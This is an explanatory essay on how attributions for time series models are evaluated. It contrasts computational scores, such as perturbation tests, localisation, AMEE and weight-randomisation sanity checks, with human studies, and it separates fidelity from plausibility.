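# Human judgement and computational scores in evaluating attributions for time series models

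## Attributions for time series models and the ways of judging them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an ordered set of observations, each holding one value in a univariate series or several in a multivariate series. The parallel signals in a multivariate series are its channels. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is multivariate because it records the heart's electrical activity from several leads at once. Ten seconds of a twelve-lead ECG at 500 samples a second contain 60,000 numbers. A shop's daily ice-cream sales, listed with each day's temperature, also form a multivariate series, though a much shorter one.

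A classification model assigns a whole series to a class. It might take an ECG and return the probability that the patient has left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. A forecasting model predicts how a series will continue. It might take eight weeks of sales and temperatures and predict that a shop will sell 520 tubs next Saturday. Many of the most accurate models of both kinds are deep neural networks, and nobody can tell why they made a prediction by reading their millions of parameters. A cardiologist using the first model and a shop manager using the second may both want to know what in the data led to the prediction.

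### From a prediction to a heatmap

An attribution is one answer to that request. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features. For the ECG this means one number per sample per lead, and for the forecast one number per day per variable. Suppose the sales model predicts 400 tubs on average and 520 for this Saturday. An attribution might split the difference of 120 into +90 for the recent temperatures, +50 for last week's sales and −20 for a slump in the first week of the record. Many methods aim for exactly this kind of bookkeeping:

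$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $x'$ is a reference input that $x$ is compared with, and $\phi_i$ is the share of feature $i$.

Drawing these numbers as colour over the plotted signal turns the attribution into a heatmap. This is harder with a line plot than with a photograph, where every pixel can take a colour, because most of the plot is empty space. Schlegel and Keim (2021) reviewed the workarounds in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*. Some designers colour a dot at every time point, but later dots cover earlier ones. Others colour the line itself, which can disappear where the colour scale runs to white, or omit the signal and show only a strip of coloured cells. Coloured bands behind the line keep both signal and attribution visible, but Schlegel and Keim judge that non-experts need longer to understand them.

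Methods differ in how they compute the numbers. The gradient method measures how much the class score would change if each input value changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Integrated Gradients, a later variant, adds up these gradients along a path from the reference input to the real one. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works instead with the last convolutional layer of a network, whose feature maps show where in the input certain learned patterns occur. The method weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse heatmap.

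LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the model's internals. It blanks out random pieces of the input, records the output each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the attribution. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction, adds the features one at a time, measures how far each one shifts the prediction, and averages those shifts over every possible order. Sarpong and Commey put the limit for exact calculation at about twenty features, so with 60,000 samples, SHAP users have to use a random subset of the orders or group the time points into segments.

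Two attributions for the same prediction can differ even if neither contains a mistake. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives all the credit to the second input, because only that one has changed. Choosing a reference is difficult for signals because a stretch of ECG has no natural "off" state, as Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRAIL*. One can replace it with a flat line, noise or an artificial signal of similar make-up, and the choice frequently dominates the resulting explanation. The disagreements are large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A user who sees one heatmap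 cannot tell that another method would have highlighted a different part of the signal.

### Why signals are harder to read than photographs

Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which their method, combined with a finer-grained gradient map, picks out the cat's stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Anyone can name these features and agree that they belong to a cat. Being able to name the highlighted features also makes errors easy to catch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse pictures, a mistake that a viewer needs no training to see. The same work warns that the gap between seeing an attribution and knowing what it means is much larger for a multivariate time series.

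A heartbeat also has named parts, but only people who have learned them can recognise them. The P-wave marks the activation of the atria, the QRS complex is the sharp spike produced by the ventricles, and the T-wave marks their recovery. Cardiologists read left-ventricular hypertrophy chiefly from the voltage of the QRS complex. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) places the QRS complex between 20 milliseconds before the tip of the spike and 80 milliseconds after it, the ST segment in the next 120 milliseconds, and the T-wave in the 160 after that. A band of colour that sits a twentieth of a second too far to the right can therefore point to a different event in the heart, and a layperson would not see the difference.

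Experts also have trouble with heatmaps over single time points. Menadjiev and colleagues argue that the message "sample 137 was important" may locate the evidence but does not express the pattern or its clinical meaning. In their example heartbeat, two samples of the same height lie in different waves, and nothing in a sample-by-sample view distinguishes them. Schlegel and Keim note that time series heatmaps often place a highly relevant point next to an irrelevant one. This puzzles experts too, who expect a model to have learned patterns over time rather than isolated instants.

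Also, the pattern may not be located at any one point in time. The sales forecast could depend on sales rising through June and being higher on Saturdays than on weekdays. Neither pattern belongs to a particular day, so a heatmap over days can only colour scattered Saturdays, and the manager has to guess why.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, demonstrated this difficulty with a model they had built by hand, so they knew how it worked. The model distinguished slow waves, at around 1 cycle per second, from faster ones at around 4. It used one filter to pass only frequencies below 2.5 cycles per second and another to pass only those above, then compared how much of the signal came through each. Integrated Gradients over time points produced regular stripes along the wave, and a reader could hardly recover the rule from them. When Kechris and colleagues expressed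 the attribution over frequencies, it showed a single component, at 1 or 4 cycles per second. The model and the calculation were the same in both cases, so using time points as the unit obscured the rule. Their network is tiny and the task suits their argument, but the problem also occurs in trained models. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) reports that, for several deep networks and attribution methods, the heatmaps over time and frequency did not correspond to each other.

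Photographs can have this problem too. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a decision that no single patch of the picture can explain. Such cases are unusual for images, though, and a viewer would notice the brown tint anyway. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* on artificial time series because signals are hard to interpret by eye, whereas people looking at photographs can often rely on what they see and ignore the explanation.

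### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests of a heatmap's quality into three levels, and researchers still use this scheme.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher chooses a formal quantity as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and computes it without human participants. All computational scores are of this type. Perturbation scores measure how far the model's output moves when the points that the attribution ranks highest are altered. Localisation scores measure the overlap between the highlighted region and a region known to matter. Human-grounded evaluation gives laypeople a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations. Application-grounded evaluation is the most direct and most expensive test, because experts perform the real task. For example,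 cardiologists diagnose patients while viewing the heatmaps, and the researcher checks whether they catch more of the model's errors.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the level of evaluation that involves no people was most appropriate for kinds of explanation that human experiments had already validated, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. On their account, a score's credibility depends partly on earlier studies with people, and such studies are scarce for heatmaps over signals.

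Studies that involve people commonly use two measurements, forward simulation and self-report. In forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation and must predict the model's hidden output. The prediction counts as correct if it matches that output, even when the output itself is wrong. In self-report, people rate how helpful, clear or trustworthy they found the explanation. The two measurements can disagree, since a person may feel well informed and still predict badly.

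### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is how accurately an attribution reflects what drove the model. Baer and colleagues call it correctness, and many others call it faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the attribution looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that the two must be kept separate because an explanation can have either one without the other. Their paper is about language models, but its definitions also apply to signals. They add that fidelity is a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and loses some accuracy, so it is more useful to ask how much is lost than whether any is.

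An invented case shows the difference. A hospital trains a model to detect a blocked coronary artery from the ECG. Clinical guidelines tell doctors to look at the ST segment, the stretch between the spike and the T-wave. But most of the positive recordings in the training data came from ambulance monitors, which leave a faint electrical hum on the trace, and the model has learned to respond to the hum. An attribution method produces a heatmap that highlights the ST segment, and a cardiologist accepts it because that is where a cardiologist would look. Yet flattening the ST segment doesn't change the prediction, while filtering out the hum reverses it. The heatmap is plausible but misrepresents how the model works, and it makes a model that should be withdrawn look sound. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that this combination may be the worst of all. Their example is a judge who relies on a false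 explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Conversely, a doctor with the guideline in mind might mark down a heatmap for covering parts of the beat that the model may well use. *TRACE* (2026) presents a real model for acute coronary occlusion whose heatmaps covered the QRS complex and the T-wave as well as the ST segment. *TRACE* defends the wider spread on physiological grounds, since a blocked artery disturbs the whole heartbeat. That is a reason to find the heatmaps plausible, but it doesn't show that they are true of the model. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) warns that attribution methods may give too much weight to the tall spike in the QRS complex simply because it is tall.

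Baer and colleagues describe the promise of an attribution as depending on two steps. The attribution must accurately reflect the model, and the reader must then understand it accurately. Computational scores aim to measure the first step. Forward simulation tests what the reader has understood, while a self-report records only what the reader believes they have understood. Jacovi and Goldberg want human opinion kept out of any test of fidelity, yet they list forward simulation among the existing ways of assessing it, so computational and human evidence are less clearly separated than the definitions suggest.

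Researchers disagree about whether computational scores suffice to judge attributions for time series models or whether people must also be part of the test. Some hold that scores suffice, because fidelity is a fact about the model and a person looking at a heatmap can judge only its plausibility. Others hold that human judgement is also needed, because an attribution exists to inform someone and no score measures whether it does. Still others propose measuring attributions against regions that experts have marked in advance, or giving people something other than a heatmap over time points, such as a counterfactual (a minimally altered signal that the model would classify differently) or a prototype (a typical example of a class).

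## The case for computational scores alone

A heatmap is meant to show which parts of the input affected a model's prediction. If it marks the third heartbeat in an ECG as decisive, altering that heartbeat should change the prediction, and a computer can test this without anyone looking at the heatmap. Researchers who rely on scores alone think such tests are the proper way to judge an attribution, and that asking people adds noise at best.

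### Perturbation scores

A model might give an ECG a 0.90 probability of showing left-ventricular hypertrophy. A researcher divides the recording into segments, ranks them by attribution and replaces the highest-ranked segment with neutral values, such as the average of the signal. The probability falls to 0.60. Replacing the top two segments lowers it to 0.35, and replacing the top three lowers it to 0.20. A second attribution method ranks the segments differently, and replacing its top one, two and three segments gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70.

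The score is the average drop over the $K$ steps:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(x) - f(x_{(k)})\right]$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the recording with its top $k$ segments replaced. The drops for the first method are 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70, which average 0.52. The drops for the second are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.12. The model evidently depended much more on the segments that the first method ranked highest. Averaging over the steps also gives a higher score to a method that puts the most important segment first. A method that produced probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20 would end at the same probability as the first method but score only 0.28.

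Researchers compare these numbers with the effect of replacing segments at random, because damage to any part of a signal may disturb a model. If random replacement lowers the probability by 0.50 on average, the first method's 0.52 is barely better than random. Researchers can also replace the lowest-ranked segments first, which should leave the probability close to 0.90 if the attribution is good. Or they can start with a blank signal, restore the top-ranked segments first and measure how quickly the probability recovers. Forecasting models don't produce a class probability, so researchers measure how far the predicted values move.

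### Localisation scores

A localisation score requires a region known to matter. An attribution gives every sample a value, so the researcher must also choose a cut-off, for instance by treating the 30 highest values as the highlight. Suppose the known region covers samples 101 to 130 of a recording, and a method highlights samples 110 to 139. The two bands share 21 samples, so the highlight covers 70% of the known region. Intersection over union is stricter because it also penalises the 9 highlighted samples outside the region. It divides the shared samples by all the samples in either band, which gives 21/39, or 0.54. Without that penalty, a method could get a perfect score by highlighting the whole recording.

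It is hard to know which region of a signal an attribution should highlight, so researchers often build artificial signals in which only one raised stretch separates the two classes. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) doubt that even this identifies the right region, because a model may need only part of the raised stretch and may pick up information from outside it. An accurate attribution would then overlap imperfectly with the stretch and receive a lower score.

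With real signals, an expert usually has to mark the region. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such labels as a test of fidelity because the labels record what a model should use. An explanation should be as accurate for a wrong prediction as for a right one, and a model that is wrong may well have relied on something no expert would mark. Strictly applied, the case for scores alone therefore rests mainly on perturbation, and on localisation only where the researcher has good reason to think the model uses the region.

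### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and its heatmap for one picture, then replaced the network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, until none were left. They computed a new heatmap at each stage. If the heatmap stays the same throughout, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In a second version, they randomised each layer on its own. In a similar test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

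The plain gradient method and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced heatmaps that hardly changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the outputs of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and which Selvaraju and colleagues used for their photograph of the cat. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no model or training data, and its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps.

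The outline of a bird remained visible in Integrated Gradients heatmaps after the researchers had randomised many layers. Yet the rank correlation with the original attribution, counting positive and negative values separately, dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A viewer would have called the heatmaps similar even though they no longer matched the original on which pixels supported the prediction and which counted against it.

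Only a failure is informative in this test. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass, since the speckle would change with every new set of weights. The result can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Still, the test eliminated methods that had performed very well on other measures, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

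### The first scores for time series

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) adapted perturbation tests from images to time series in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. They trained a small convolutional network and a small recurrent network on ten datasets, including heartbeats and pedestrian counts, and added larger networks where available. They computed attributions with five methods and altered the time points whose attribution exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile.

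Schlegel and colleagues had to decide how to replace the points an attribution marked as important, because signals have no natural "off" state. A zero in a sensor reading, for example, may indicate a fault. They tried zeros and also inverted values, meaning the maximum minus the original. Because these changes treat each time point as independent, they added two that act on whole stretches. One reverses the order of the points in an important stretch, and the other replaces each point with the stretch's mean. They also made every change at random positions. If an attribution is sound, changing the points it marks should reduce the model's accuracy more than the random changes do.

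The results depended heavily on how points were replaced. In the small convolutional network, inverting the points that SHAP ranked highest gave a normalised accuracy change of 0.46, but inverting random points gave 0.45. Inversion did so much damage that it hardly mattered which points were inverted. Replacing stretches with their mean distinguished SHAP from random selection much better, with changes of 0.29 and 0.10 respectively. The results also depended on the type of network. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions back through the network relative to a reference input, had the largest effect of all on the convolutional network when points were replaced with zeros, at 0.48, but no effect on the recurrent network. Schlegel and colleagues concluded that SHAP worked on all the models, that several other methods suited particular architectures, and that LIME did worst, probably because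 it had to handle so many time points.

They called these results preliminary, and averages over ten dissimilar datasets support little more than a preliminary conclusion. The approach spread anyway. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) proposed two measures for forecasting models, where little evaluation had been done.

### Comparing many methods at once

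Turbé and colleagues applied six attribution methods to three types of neural network on three datasets: an artificial one, one of ECGs and one of sensor recordings called FordA. They first had to address a known objection that a model trained only on clean signals may react to a corrupted signal simply because it is unfamiliar. The drop in the model's output would then have little to do with the information removed. An earlier remedy was to delete the important points from the training data as well and retrain the model. Turbé and colleagues objected that the retrained model might rely on different time points, so the test would no longer be about the model that the attribution was meant to explain.

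Their own solution was to corrupt the training data. They replaced up to 80% of the time points in each batch with random noise, in blocks of one to seven points, so that the models were used to such corruption before the evaluation. This requires control over the training, which someone who has bought a finished model doesn't have. They then removed points from the top of each ranking and computed the area under the curve of lost output. A larger area means the method ranked the important points higher. The results for the ECG data were as follows.

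| Attribution method | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| GradShap | 0.262 | 0.357 | 0.584 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.156 | 0.465 | 0.539 |
| DeepLift | 0.165 | 0.280 | 0.441 |
| KernelShap | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random ranking | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

Shapley Value Sampling and KernelShap both estimate the Shapley value, but Shapley Value Sampling came first or near the top in every column, while KernelShap did no better than chance. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the theory the two methods share. Across all three datasets, Shapley Value Sampling was best or joint best in eight of the nine combinations of data and network, though it also needed the most computing time.

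Turbé and colleagues also checked whether the size of an attribution means anything beyond its rank. If it does, removing points that hold half of the total positive attribution should reduce the output by about half. None of the six methods showed this proportional relationship. A point with an attribution of 0.10 was likely to matter more than one with 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction. Users who read the depth of a colour as a share of the decision would be misled, and only a measurement on the model could have revealed this problem.

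### AMEE

*AMEE* (Model-Agnostic Explanation Evaluation; Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) combines many perturbation tests into a single ranking. Earlier researchers, including Schlegel and colleagues, had averaged changes in accuracy over several datasets, even though the same change does not mean the same thing in each. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a number that could be compared across them.

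They train a panel of up to five different classifiers, which they call referees, and keep only those that reach a required accuracy. Then they take the heatmaps from one attribution method, replace the highest-ranked time points in the test data, gradually extend the replacement to the whole series, and record each referee's accuracy along the way. A method that finds the informative points makes accuracy fall early, which leaves a small area under the accuracy curve. They repeat this with four kinds of replacement, using the dataset's average either at that time point or over all time points, each with and without added random noise.

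With five referees and four replacements, each attribution method has twenty areas. Nguyen and colleagues rescale the areas within each pairing of referee and replacement, so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1. They then average each method's rescaled areas, rescale the averages in the same way and subtract each from 1. The result is the method's Explanation Power, which runs from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best.

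The rescaled score is purely relative, so some method always gets 1, even if all the candidates are poor. For that reason, Nguyen and colleagues include a random heatmap in the ranking and, where they know the true region, a perfect one. On 15 real datasets, SHAP applied to a classifier called ROCKET had the highest average, 0.84. The random heatmap averaged 0.37, higher than one of the eight real methods. On GunPoint, a set of recordings of hand movements, the random heatmap scored 0.81 and beat four of the real methods, so a user who chose one of those four by appearance would have had a lower-scoring heatmap than a random one.

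To validate AMEE's ranking, Nguyen and colleagues compared it with localisation scores on ten artificial datasets and found high agreement, with some exceptions. On one of the datasets with irregular signals, the weights of a simple linear classifier had a middling Explanation Power of 0.50, but their overlap with the true region was 0.16, lower than a random heatmap's 0.36. They also used recordings of people jumping, for which a sports expert had identified the parts of the movement that distinguish a correct jump from one with bent knees or a stumble on landing. The three methods that AMEE ranked highest highlighted those parts, while Integrated Gradients, which it ranked last, did not.

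However, AMEE measures whether the highlighted points carry information about the class, which is not quite the same as fidelity. The referees are usually different classifiers from the one that produced the heatmap. If that model relies on a pattern that the referees do not use, an accurate heatmap of the pattern will score badly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure how informative an explanation is. Their longer account of the framework, *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (2023), presents it as a way to recommend a method for a given dataset. *XAIVIER* (2024) presents a web application that recommends the method with the most faithful explanations for a user's own time series.

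### Scores in papers from 2026

Papers that introduce attribution methods still often evaluate them with scores alone. In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) explain a forecasting model by tracking how the model's internal representation of the data changes as the input window moves forward in time. To test the explanation, they replace the past time points that the method ranks highest with the average of the series. A forecast step passes if this changes the prediction by at least a minimum amount and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked points does.

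On weather data, 96.3% of the forecast steps passed with the new method, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP (a version of SHAP for sequences), 48.5% for Integrated Gradients and 7.4% for a random ranking. The new method took 15 seconds, while TimeSHAP took 133 and Integrated Gradients took 259. On influenza data, however, Integrated Gradients passed on 76.1% of steps and the new method on 67.1%. Li and colleagues also observe that their heatmaps are smoother than TimeSHAP's and suggest this makes them easier to read. They call this a qualitative impression and leave a study with people to future work.

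In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) evaluated Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on a heartbeat classifier. They removed and restored the top-ranked samples, ran sanity checks and tested whether adding noise changed the heatmaps. They also found that 61.4% of the attribution fell on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P-wave and 14.2% on the T-wave, which they say aligns precisely with the way cardiologists read an ECG. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that match is evidence of plausibility, and only the removal tests and sanity checks bear on fidelity.

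### Why approval is no evidence of fidelity

The most important argument for scores is that fidelity is a fact about the model. Whether a network used the ST segment depends on its weights and the input, not on what cardiologists think. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge fidelity because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". A person looking at a heatmap has no independent knowledge of what the model did, so they can only compare the heatmap with their own idea of what it should have done.

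The same point can be put in terms of probability. Approval by an expert changes the odds that a heatmap is accurate by a factor that depends on how often experts approve of accurate and inaccurate heatmaps:

$$\frac{P(\text{accurate}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{inaccurate}\mid\text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{inaccurate})} \times \frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{accurate})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{inaccurate})}$$

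If cardiologists approve of any heatmap that highlights the ST segment, regardless of what the model used, the last fraction is 1 and their approval does not change the odds. In the invented case of the ambulance recordings, a cardiologist would probably reject an accurate heatmap of the hum as nonsense, so the fraction is below 1 and approval makes it more likely that the heatmap is wrong.

If a model has learned what experts know, a heatmap that an expert likes is usually accurate. Many models may have done so, but a hospital asks for an explanation because it doesn't know whether its own model is one of them. The expert's approval can't settle this, because treating it as evidence of accuracy assumes that the model has learned what experts know. Turbé and colleagues make the same criticism of early evaluations, which compared heatmaps with the expectations of an observer or a domain expert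 and so assumed that a network should use the features a human would.

Adebayo and colleagues provide evidence that this danger exists in practice. They found that people had adopted methods whose heatmaps looked excellent but barely changed when the model was destroyed. They also point out that visual appeal had often guided the development of such methods. If researchers keep the methods that people like, then over time the surviving methods will look more convincing, whether or not they are correct.

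Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either, according to Jacovi and Goldberg. They imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the explanations with real words more convincing, trust the classifier in those cases and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't describe how the classifier worked. A similar system for heartbeat signals could draw neat bands over heartbeats for correct predictions and scattered dots for wrong ones. It would do well in a study of doctors' accuracy but fail a perturbation test.

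### Whether people can read the signals

Schlegel and colleagues' second reason for using scores was that raw time series are large and even domain experts can hardly interpret them, so people cannot feasibly judge an explanation by inspecting it alongside the data. Viewers who cannot tell that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of a signal can judge only its colours and tidiness. Advocates of user studies dispute that this difficulty justifies leaving people out of the evaluation.

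In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) write that qualitative evaluations "might have a limited potential" for time series and that researchers should prioritise quantitative ones. Later researchers have cited the survey as advising against evaluation by users, but its wording is milder. Rojat and colleagues also write that qualitative assessment may be better suited to explanations meant for users or decision makers, and they suggest that surgeons who use a system for grading surgical skill could say whether they find its explanations relevant.

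The survey is not independent support either, because it attributes the advice to "Arnout et al.", which is the paper by Schlegel and colleagues cited without its first author. Both sources therefore rest on the same judgement about what experts can read, and the 2019 paper did not test that judgement on any experts. The survey does show how little evaluation was being done, since 19 of the 31 methods in its overview came with no evaluation of their explanations. Insisting on a simple computed check was therefore a considerable improvement.

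The claim is also much stronger for some signals than others. Cardiologists spend years learning to read ECGs, and the sports expert in the AMEE study could say exactly which part of a jump mattered. Few people have comparable training in reading industrial sensor output.

### Cost and repeatability

Scores also take less time and labour to produce than human studies. Turbé and colleagues compared 54 combinations of method, network and dataset. A human study that gave each combination its own group of 30 participants would need 1,620 people, and the researchers would have to recruit again if they changed the cut-off or added a seventh method. A computer can repeat the whole evaluation overnight. Another laboratory with the same code, data and random seeds can obtain the same numbers, whereas a new group of participants might give different results.

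Computational scores are easier to obtain than human judgements, which matters because there are many attribution methods to choose from and several are worse than a random ranking on some datasets. Showing those to doctors would waste their time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using AMEE to shortlist methods before user studies, which they describe as costly and difficult to reproduce. *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025), a doctoral thesis on the same framework, likewise presents automated evaluation as a way to filter out problematic techniques. In its two case studies, domain experts then confirmed that AMEE had found the right parts of the data.

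Turbé and colleagues followed a similar order. They asked clinicians which heart condition would make a useful example, and the clinicians chose right bundle branch block, a delay in the signal that activates the right side of the heart. They then examined the heatmap from the method with the best overall scores. It highlighted a compact region that cardiologists also use for this diagnosis, but it showed the model relying almost entirely on one lead, while other common criteria use different leads. Because the method had already passed a test of fidelity, they could treat this reliance as a finding about the model rather than a possible error in the heatmap.

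Computational scores are easy to repeat, but repeating them is only useful if they measure what they should, and researchers have found reasons to doubt that they do. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) examines how much the results behind the averages vary, and *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) studies perturbations whose effect depends on the class.

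### Which arguments exclude people

Of these arguments, the one about unreadable signals comes closest to excluding people altogether. People who can't make sense of a signal can't judge by inspection whether a heatmap over it is clear, useful or accurate. But they can still take part in forward simulation, where they predict the model's output instead of rating the heatmap.

The argument from fidelity rules out anyone's judgement, even an expert cardiologist's, but only as evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement, expert labels and users' performance as such evidence, but they say that users' performance is important for evaluating whether explanations are useful in some applications. Someone who accepts their argument can therefore run a perturbation test to find out whether a heatmap is faithful to the model and a user study to find out whether it helps. The argument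 supports using scores alone only when nothing besides fidelity is being evaluated.

The cost of human evaluation is a reason to compute the scores first and involve people once few candidate attributions remain, but it does not rule out human judgement in principle.

Human judgement has no role in evaluating an attribution that no person will read. Nguyen and colleagues mention that some programs use attributions when searching for counterfactuals, to decide which parts of a signal to alter first. An engineer might similarly use them to discard sensors that a model ignores. A clear or convincing heatmap makes no difference to such a program, and a perturbation score measures nearly everything that matters for its task.

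## The case for adding human judgement

Most attributions have a human reader, such as a cardiologist or a shop manager. Many researchers who want to involve these readers in the evaluation accept that a heatmap must accurately reflect the model and that scores are a reasonable way to test this. But even when a heatmap does reflect the model accurately, its reader may learn nothing from it.

### Two links between the model and the reader

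The argument rests on Baer and colleagues' distinction between two links, one from the model to the attribution and one from the attribution to the reader's understanding. Scores measure only how well the attribution reflects the model. Baer and colleagues describe the link between accuracy and understanding as "largely untested".

Even a soundly calculated heatmap could fail to show a reader how the model works. A heatmap over the ST segment shows a cardiologist which part of the signal the model relied on, but not whether the model responds to the segment's height, its slope or a faint hum on top of it. The cardiologist has to infer that from many examples and may get it wrong. The striped heatmaps of Kechris and colleagues' hand-built model are an extreme case, because the calculation was sound but the stripes revealed little of the model's rule.

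A better score may also make no difference to readers. Baer and colleagues suggest that an improvement may be too small to notice, or may affect a part of the signal that readers ignore. Readers may also learn enough from an imperfect heatmap and draw the wrong conclusion only when its errors pass some threshold. Suppose one method highlights 95% of the region a model uses and another highlights 85%. The first scores higher on localisation, but if both clearly highlight the same wave, a cardiologist would probably draw the same conclusion from either.

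Even so, as Baer and colleagues point out, researchers routinely report higher scores as evidence of better explanations. In doing so, they assume that users benefit. Li and colleagues, for example, had perturbation results for their forecasting method but only their own impression of how readable its heatmaps were.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender cannot claim success until someone confirms that it arrived and made sense. However, people can also understand a false explanation, so the comparison supports adding human judgement to computational scores rather than replacing them.

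### How rarely researchers ask people

Three reviews of explainable AI agree that human evaluation is uncommon, but differ widely on how uncommon. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. For *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues had a language model answer questions about explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, for papers from the last decade.

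| Review | Papers | Share that evaluated explanations with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure is probably much too low. Suh and colleagues kept only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and found a human study in 128 of them. Their list of phrases did not include "user study", so a paper that used only that term would have been missed. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many. If all 607 belonged to the larger collection, the share would be at least 3.3%. Suh and colleagues respond to such doubts by noting that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%.

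Suh and colleagues read the 237 relevant papers that used one of the phrases and found that 46% reported no human evaluation. In these papers, some researchers considered their method explainable by design. Others had compared its output with human-made labels, which Suh and colleagues did not count as asking people about the explanation.

Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers they reviewed offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. The share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the years, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the field of application, or about 5% of all the papers. Nauta and colleagues promote automated measures in their review, rather than user studies. They also found that 73 papers had measured just one property of the explanations, often agreement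 with prior knowledge. Such agreement shows plausibility, so many of the papers with quantitative evaluation had not tested fidelity either.

Of the more recent papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted, 56% claimed to include a fidelity test, about five times the share that claimed to include a user study. These figures are approximate, because the language model's answers matched a human check in 88% of a sample of only 25. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they note that user studies are more common.

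They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had evaluated their explanations with a user study. Fifteen had struggled to explain the results to end users, and fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, but it suggests that both tasks are difficult in practice.

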